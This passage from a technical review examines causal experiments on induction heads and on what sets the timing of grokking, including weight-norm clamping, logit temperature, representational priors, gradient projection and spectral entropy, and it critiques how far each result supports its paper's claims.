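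The measurements are therefore compatible. Data that strengthens induction heads improves the prediction of repeated text, and training that suppresses copying makes it worse, but the ability to infer a task from examples can develop in both cases. This is consistent with the evidence that function-vector heads matter more for such tasks. The results do not support the broad claim that induction heads produce every kind of in-context learning. The influence experiments support a narrower claim about long text, though even there the data might have acted partly through other components.

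The models also differ in size. Those in the influence experiments have at most 160 million parameters and may be too small to do well on the tasks used with HAPAX. Repeating those experiments on models with a billion parameters, with both kinds of test, would show whether the selected examples also affect the models' ability to infer a task.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

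That repeat would still not show whether the induction heads carried the effect. For that, researchers have to change the data and the circuit independently. One design trains four models from the same initial weights, using ordinary or enriched data, with induction either allowed or blocked. If *Y* is the improvement in loss over a long text, then

$$\text{total effect}=Y_{enriched,\ allowed}-Y_{ordinary,\ allowed}$$

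$$\text{effect without induction}=Y_{enriched,\ blocked}-Y_{ordinary,\ blocked}$$

Suppose enriched data improved the score by 0.10 nats with induction allowed and by 0.02 nats with it blocked. Then 0.08 nats of the improvement would depend on induction, and the other 0.02 would not. If the improvement were the same in both cases, the induction heads would be a side effect of the data that did not contribute to the improvement in this score.

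The block has to apply to every head throughout training, so that no other head can take over. It could stop each token from attending to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the same token. A control should block the same number of other positions at similar distances, since any block also removes information that other mechanisms use. The researchers would then need to test the model on repeated random sequences to check that it hadn't learned another way to copy.

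This design tests whether the benefit of the enriched data depends on induction. To test whether earlier induction is enough to produce that benefit, researchers could keep the data ordinary and help the induction circuit directly, by clamping its attention or using smeared keys. If that improved the score as much as the enriched data did, the circuit could account for the whole effect. Researchers should run both tests with several seeds and score copying and task inference separately, because the same data could improve one through induction heads and the other without them.

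## What sets the timing of grokking: correlation put to the test

Nanda and colleagues' progress measures showed that a network starts to build the general solution long before it groks, but not why the wait lasts 10,000 epochs rather than 1,000 or 100,000. Researchers have proposed several quantities that might determine the timing, and have tested some of them by changing them during training. They have argued longest about the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

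### The dispute over weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that networks generalise when their weights are of moderate size. On their account, as *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) summarises it, grokking is the drift from a high initial norm to one at which the network generalises. If weight decay shrinks the norm from $w_0$ at a steady proportional rate γ, the norm reaches a critical value $w_c$ at time

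$$t=\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

Since γ is proportional to the strength of the decay, halving the decay doubles the wait.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained the same drift through competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it gradually favours the more efficient circuit. With enough training examples, this is the general one, because memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general solution needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. On this account, the weight norm falls as the circuits change, but its fall isn't the ultimate cause of the change.

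Golechha (2024) found grokking on image and text data without weight decay and with a rising weight norm, and concluded that the norm only correlates with grokking and doesn't cause it. Others have objected that what matters is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Observing more runs couldn't settle the disagreement, because a norm that falls before grokking in one setting and rises in another might be irrelevant in both or matter only in the first.

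### Holding the norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) began with observations that seemed to strongly support a critical norm. Their main model is a small network without attention that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its weight norm rises while it memorises, then falls. They define grokking as reaching 90% accuracy on unseen pairs, which happens when the norm is about 55. That value varied by only 1 to 2% when they raised the share of pairs used for training from 30% to 65%.

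They then held the norm at other values. After each update, they multiplied all the weights by one number, so that

$$W\leftarrow \frac{\rho\,w_c}{\lVert W\rVert}\,W$$

where $w_c$ is the norm at which the unaltered network groks and ρ is the chosen multiple of it. They left the optimiser's running averages alone. Unlike Singh and colleagues' clamps, this one doesn't supply any part of the solution, and the network remains free to move weight between layers.

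The network grokked at every norm tested, so it doesn't have to reach a norm of 55 to grok. But the norm it was held at had a large effect on when it grokked. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking over 16 seeds.

| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (ρ = 0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (ρ = 1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
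| 62.8 (ρ = 1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (ρ = 1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

With more closely spaced values of ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, the times fit an exponential very well:

$$T_{grok}\propto e^{\alpha\rho},\qquad \alpha=7.64,\quad R^2=0.994$$

Raising the norm by a tenth of its critical value therefore slightly more than doubles the delay before grokking. In four other tests of the law, with divisors from 41 to 71, a single exponent of about 7.5 fitted all the results when each task was given its own critical norm.

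The four learning rates control for the effective learning rate. A higher norm makes each update relatively smaller, which could itself explain the delay. But if Adam's updates scale with the learning rate, the network held at a norm of 71.0 with a learning rate of 0.002 has an effective rate about 30% higher than the one held at 46.4 with a rate of 0.001, yet it took over 15 times as long to grok. Truong and colleagues put the effect of the learning rate at about a factor of two. In their table it ranges from 1.7 to 3.2, still far below the factor of 19 to 29 for the norm.

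They also checked whether the repeated rescaling itself disrupts grokking. A network repeatedly rescaled to its natural norm grokked at roughly the usual time. Rescaling the weights only once hardly changed when the network grokked, because training soon brought the norm back.

The low-norm runs behaved like ordinary runs with stronger weight decay, so the team doesn't count their speed as a separate effect of the norm. The team's further claim, that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow states at norms of 63 to 71, is less secure. The comparison covered only decay strengths of 1 and above, and the paper reports elsewhere that networks with a strength of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63. Weaker decay evidently reaches at least the lower end of that range.

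The clamp also cancels weight decay almost exactly, because decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same proportion and the rescaling reverses this. A clamped network can't lower its loss by growing, so it must use a fixed amount of weight more efficiently. This would favour the general circuit for the reason Varma and colleagues gave, even with no effective decay. The clamp results therefore don't count against circuit efficiency, though they don't test it directly.

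### Where the law stops

An earlier version of the experiment ended at 20,000 steps. No network at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by then, and the team reported that a high norm prevented grokking. With 30,000 steps, 12 to 16 of the 16 seeds grokked, depending on the learning rate, and with 160,000 steps all of them did. Within the range tested, the norm sets how quickly networks grok, and only a longer run could have corrected the first conclusion.

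At the top of that range, the wait grows more slowly than the exponential predicts. For the divisor 41, the wait at ρ = 1.30 was 39% of the predicted value. At the bottom, the smallest task failed to grok at ρ = 0.85, perhaps because the weights were too small to hold the solution.

The law also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model it held with an exponent of about 15, but only after the team removed layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With normalisation, changing the size of most weights hardly changes what the network computes, and clamping any one group of weights changed the time to grokking by at most a factor of about two. On parity, weaker weight decay could reproduce everything seen in the high-norm runs.

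Truong and colleagues therefore limit the claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. Golechha's result is compatible with this claim, because a network can grok while its norm rises if no particular norm is required, and a law measured on small arithmetic networks needn't hold for images and text. But we can't conclude that the clamp explains what Golechha saw, since nobody in this exchange held the norm fixed on image or text tasks.

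### Norm or size of the logits

Scaling up the weights also makes the logits larger. The main network multiplies its input by three weight matrices, so raising the norm by 15% should raise the logits by roughly 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the norm from the size of the logits by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. Changing the temperature can change the size of the logits while the norm stays fixed.

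With the divisor 59, raising the held norm by 15% lengthened the wait from 3,675 to 12,600 steps (medians of 12 seeds). Keeping the higher norm but restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the increase, bringing the wait down to about 5,200 steps. With the divisor 97, it removed 89%. The time the network took to memorise its training examples hardly changed, so the temperature wasn't simply making all learning faster.

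Most of the norm's effect therefore acts through the logits, at least with the usual loss. Truong attributes this to saturation. Once a network has memorised its examples and its logits are large, it gives the right answers a probability very close to 1, and the training loss produces only small gradients. Saturation can't be the full explanation, because Adam compensates for gradients that shrink uniformly. With squared error, which fixes the size of the outputs, the norm still lengthened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and the temperature test found no comparable effect through the logits.

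### Supplying the right structure, or the wrong one

In the norm experiments, nothing tells the network what the solution looks like. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether the wait is the time a network needs to form suitable internal representations. The model is a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, adding numbers modulo 97. An extra term in the loss pulls together the internal vectors of examples in the same group and pushes the others apart. Only the grouping varies:

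- True structure puts together pairs with the same sum, and so the same answer.
- Sibling structure puts together pairs with the same difference. This is wrong for the task, but a network can represent it with the same waves that it needs for addition.
- Shuffled structure assigns pairs to groups of the same sizes at random, so the network can only memorise them.

The extra term also raises the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, which on its own should slow grokking severely. Howe therefore added a norm replay. For each of 15 runs with the true structure, Howe trained a paired run from the same starting weights without the extra term, and after each update rescaled its weights to the norm that the first run had at that epoch.

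| Training | Generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| True structure | 22 of 30 |
| Sibling structure | 14 of 15 |
| Shuffled structure | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, with norm replay | 0 of 15 |

The content of the groups matters, because the shuffled runs had the same kind of extra loss at the same strengths. Howe's follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), added an orderly grouping that needs different features, in which numbers are sorted into bands by size. Only one of 15 runs generalised, so an orderly grouping works only if the features of the general solution can express it.

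These runs give weaker support to the title's claim about the delay. Ordinary training succeeded every time, so supplying the correct structure made success less reliable. At the two lower strengths of the extra term, the typical run was also slower than its ordinary counterpart. At the highest strength, six of ten runs were faster, one by a factor of 2.75, and two never finished. The shuffled runs show that a conflicting objective can block grokking, but not that the ordinary delay is a wait for the right structure.

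Applying the true structure only for the first 2,000 epochs gave better evidence. All ten follow-up runs then generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. Applying it between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 instead made generalisation 2.1 times as fast. Guiding the network towards the right representation early in training evidently still helps long after the guidance ends.

### Whether the two results are compatible

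The claims that a norm "sets the timescale" and that a structure "controls the delay" sound like competing explanations. Howe's replay might even seem to refute the norm account, since the runs with the true structure could generalise at norms where every replayed run failed.

However, the delay law would lead us to expect the replayed runs to fail, because their norms were two to three times the usual value. Even with the smaller exponent of 7.5, doubling the norm would multiply the delay by about 1,800. The law flattens at high norms, so that figure may be too high, but even a fiftieth of that increase would put grokking far beyond 50,000 epochs. The failure of all 15 runs to grok could therefore mean that grokking was either prevented or greatly delayed. The replay does rule out the changed norm as the reason some of the true-structure runs were faster.

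The norm account has more difficulty explaining why 22 runs generalised at such high norms at all. The size of the logits helps explain this. The replayed runs became almost completely certain of their training answers, with logits of around 10,000, whereas runs with either the true or the shuffled structure kept a typical confidence of 0.6 to 0.7. If a high norm is harmful mainly because it saturates the logits, a network that avoids saturation should escape much of that harm. But it still needs the right features, because the shuffled runs also avoided saturation and never generalised.

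Howe then tested the two factors together, holding the norm at values from 35 to 70 with and without the true structure. At a norm of about 45, the two versions were equally fast. At a norm ten units higher, the fitted curves imply that training is 31 times slower without the true structure but only 1.22 times slower with it. Howe therefore corrected the emphasis of the first paper, which had reported a median speed-up of 8.6 from combining the true structure with a clamped norm. The clamp accounts for that speed-up at the best norm, while the true structure limits the slowdown when the norm is too high.

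The sweep had only three seeds per value, and most of the slow ordinary runs hit the time limit, so 31 is a lower bound with a wide margin. It is still a partial replication of the delay law by a different researcher. Truong and colleagues' exponent for the attention model, divided by its critical norm of about 37, gives a slope of roughly 0.42 per unit of norm, and Howe's is 0.34. (The two groups aren't strangers, since Truong commented on the draft of Howe's first paper.)

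So the results are compatible if each is stated with its conditions. The norm determines when grokking occurs if the ordinary loss alone drives training, but adding a second influence that favours the right features largely removes that dependence.

### Curvature and movement outside the usual directions

Artificially raising Xu's curvature signal didn't make networks grok arithmetic any sooner. Xu measures the signal by taking one training step on each of two batches of examples, in both orders, and comparing the resulting weights. If the loss is flat or slopes evenly, the order makes no difference, so a large gap between the two sets of weights indicates curvature.

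Xu also tried the opposite intervention. The weights of an ordinary run move mostly along a few directions, and the curvature lies almost entirely outside them. Xu found those directions in a finished run, restarted from the same weights, and kept only the part of each gradient that lay along them:

$$g'=UU^{\top}g$$

The columns of *U* are the main directions. (*Mode Dynamics* does the reverse and removes these directions.) A milder version penalizes the part of the gradient outside them. On arithmetic tasks, both versions stopped the network from grokking within the run, and Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking.

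The newer experiments cover two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested.

| Intervention | Arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked | 9,500 to 17,500 steps | About 2,900 steps |
| One large push that raises curvature | No effect | Did not grok | About 1,500 steps |
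| Repeated small noise | No effect | About 8,500 steps | About 40% sooner |
| Gradient projection | Did not grok | About 28,500 steps | About 4,500 steps |
| Penalty | Did not grok | Did not grok | Delayed |

The table doesn't support Xu's description of necessity as a universal finding across the three tasks. Every suppressed network grokked on Dyck, and so did the projected network on SCAN. In those cases, movement outside the main directions at most affected how quickly the network grokked. The SCAN network that failed to grok under the penalty had a limited training budget. It is also odd that the milder method was the one that failed, unless the penalty did some other damage.

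Even the slowdown on Dyck is uncertain. Three untouched seeds at the same learning rate grokked at 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so the slowed run's 4,500 steps is within the normal range. The intervention that brought grokking forward to 1,500 steps is more convincing, because that run grokked earlier than all three seeds. The evidence for a speed-up on SCAN is weak. In the paper's main runs, three untouched networks at the same learning rate grokked between 6,500 and 7,200 steps, sooner than the network with added noise. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, the noise didn't make grokking happen sooner than in ordinary training.

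The five conditions lack one main control, a projection onto an equal number of random directions. Keeping a few directions out of hundreds of thousands discards much of the gradient, and a network might learn slowly for that reason alone. Random directions would probably discard even more, so a fair control would also have to match the size of the remaining gradient. Without such a control, the projection shows that the network needs to move outside its main directions, but not that it needs the curvature. All three tasks also come from Xu's own work.

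### Spectral entropy and a test that misses its target

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, whose lead author is also Truong, reports an intervention as well as forecasts. Before grokking, the spectral entropy of the internal vectors just before the output layer falls to a nearly constant level. This entropy ranges from 0 (all variation along a single line) to 1 (equal variation in all directions).

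To test whether the fall matters, the *Spectral Entropy Collapse* team mixed each example's vector with a little of another's at every training step:

$$\tilde z_i=0.9\,z_i+0.1\,z_{\sigma(i)}$$

where σ(*i*) is another example in the same batch. Ten ordinary seeds grokked after 14,360 steps on average, and ten with mixing took about 5,000 steps longer (*p* = 0.044). All ten still grokked, so whatever the mixing disrupted was rate-setting and not necessary.

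To rule out the norm here too, the team did a further 30 runs that kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary training. Of these, 28 grokked, on average about 8,300 steps later than the ten ordinary runs, so a change in norm can't explain the delay. The matched control is sound, and the larger number of seeds makes the slowdown hard to doubt.

It is much less clear that entropy caused it. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. If the other example is effectively a random one, its vector is uncorrelated with the first, and the covariance of the mixed vectors is

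$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde z)\approx(0.9^2+0.1^2)\operatorname{Cov}(z)=0.82\operatorname{Cov}(z)$$

Spectral entropy depends only on how the variation is shared among directions. Mixing multiplies all of the variation by 0.82, which leaves the shares unchanged, so it doesn't raise the entropy directly. Entropy was higher in the mixed runs, but that must have come from what the networks learned, and slower learning of the general solution would also produce it.

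Mixing could also slow learning regardless of its effect on entropy. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, each example's logits now include a tenth of another example's, which makes the right answer harder to produce with confidence. The paper acknowledges side effects like this, such as changed gradients, so it calls its evidence "interventional" and not fully causal. One way to check would be to add noise that lowers accuracy by the same amount.

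A fall in entropy isn't sufficient for grokking either. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the usual level, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The paper suggests that such networks lack the right bias towards wave-like features. But Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on the same divisor, and it grokked with every seed, so some detail of the set-up probably explains the failure.

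### Several causes of one delay

These experiments changed the norm, the temperature, the extra loss, the permitted directions and the internal vectors, and each change moved the date in at least one setting. A simple model, not taken from any of the papers, shows how that can happen. Suppose the general circuit has strength *g*, which grows at a rate *r* proportional to its current size, and the network groks when *g* reaches a level θ at which it outweighs the memorised solution. Then

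$$\frac{dg}{dt}=rg,\qquad T=\frac1r\ln\frac{\theta}{g_0}$$

| Change | Steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| None (*r* = 0.001, $g_0$ = 0.001, θ = 0.5) | 6,215 |
| Growth half as fast | 12,429 |
| Circuit ten times stronger at the start | 3,912 |
| Memorised solution half as strong | 5,521 |

All three quantities causally affect when grokking happens, and an experimenter who could change only one of them would find a clean dose-response curve for it. The mechanism is the growth of a particular circuit, not any of these quantities. The size of an effect also doesn't show which quantity is most important, because the factors of 19 for the norm and 2.7 for early structure partly reflect how much the researchers changed each one.

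Changing two things at once is more informative. In this model, a head start shortens the wait by 37% whether growth is fast or slow. If the true structure only gave the circuit a head start, it should shorten the wait by the same proportion at every norm. In Howe's sweep, it had no effect on speed at a norm of 45 but, going by the fitted curves, made grokking about 25 times faster at 55. So the extra loss must also keep the circuit growing when a high norm would otherwise slow it, perhaps because it still produces useful gradients after the ordinary loss has saturated.

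Swapping properties between training runs can separate what determines when a network groks from what determines the solution it learns. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, took pairs of half-trained transformers that had not yet grokked and gave one network either the norm of the other's weights or their direction, meaning the full list of weights divided by its norm. Training then continued without further intervention. Over 20 pairs on two arithmetic tasks, the final network always used frequencies closer to those of the run that had supplied the direction. A random direction equally far away had no such effect, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

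Swapping the norm didn't change the frequencies, but it shifted the time of grokking about 30% of the way towards the other run's. Nothing held the new norm in place afterwards, which would explain why the effect was so small. The result fits the clamp experiments, which suggested that the norm affects when the network generalises but has little to do with which solution it finds. Truong and colleagues make the same distinction. Although they changed the time of grokking by a factor of 19 through the norm alone, they state that this doesn't establish that a falling norm causes the Fourier features to form.
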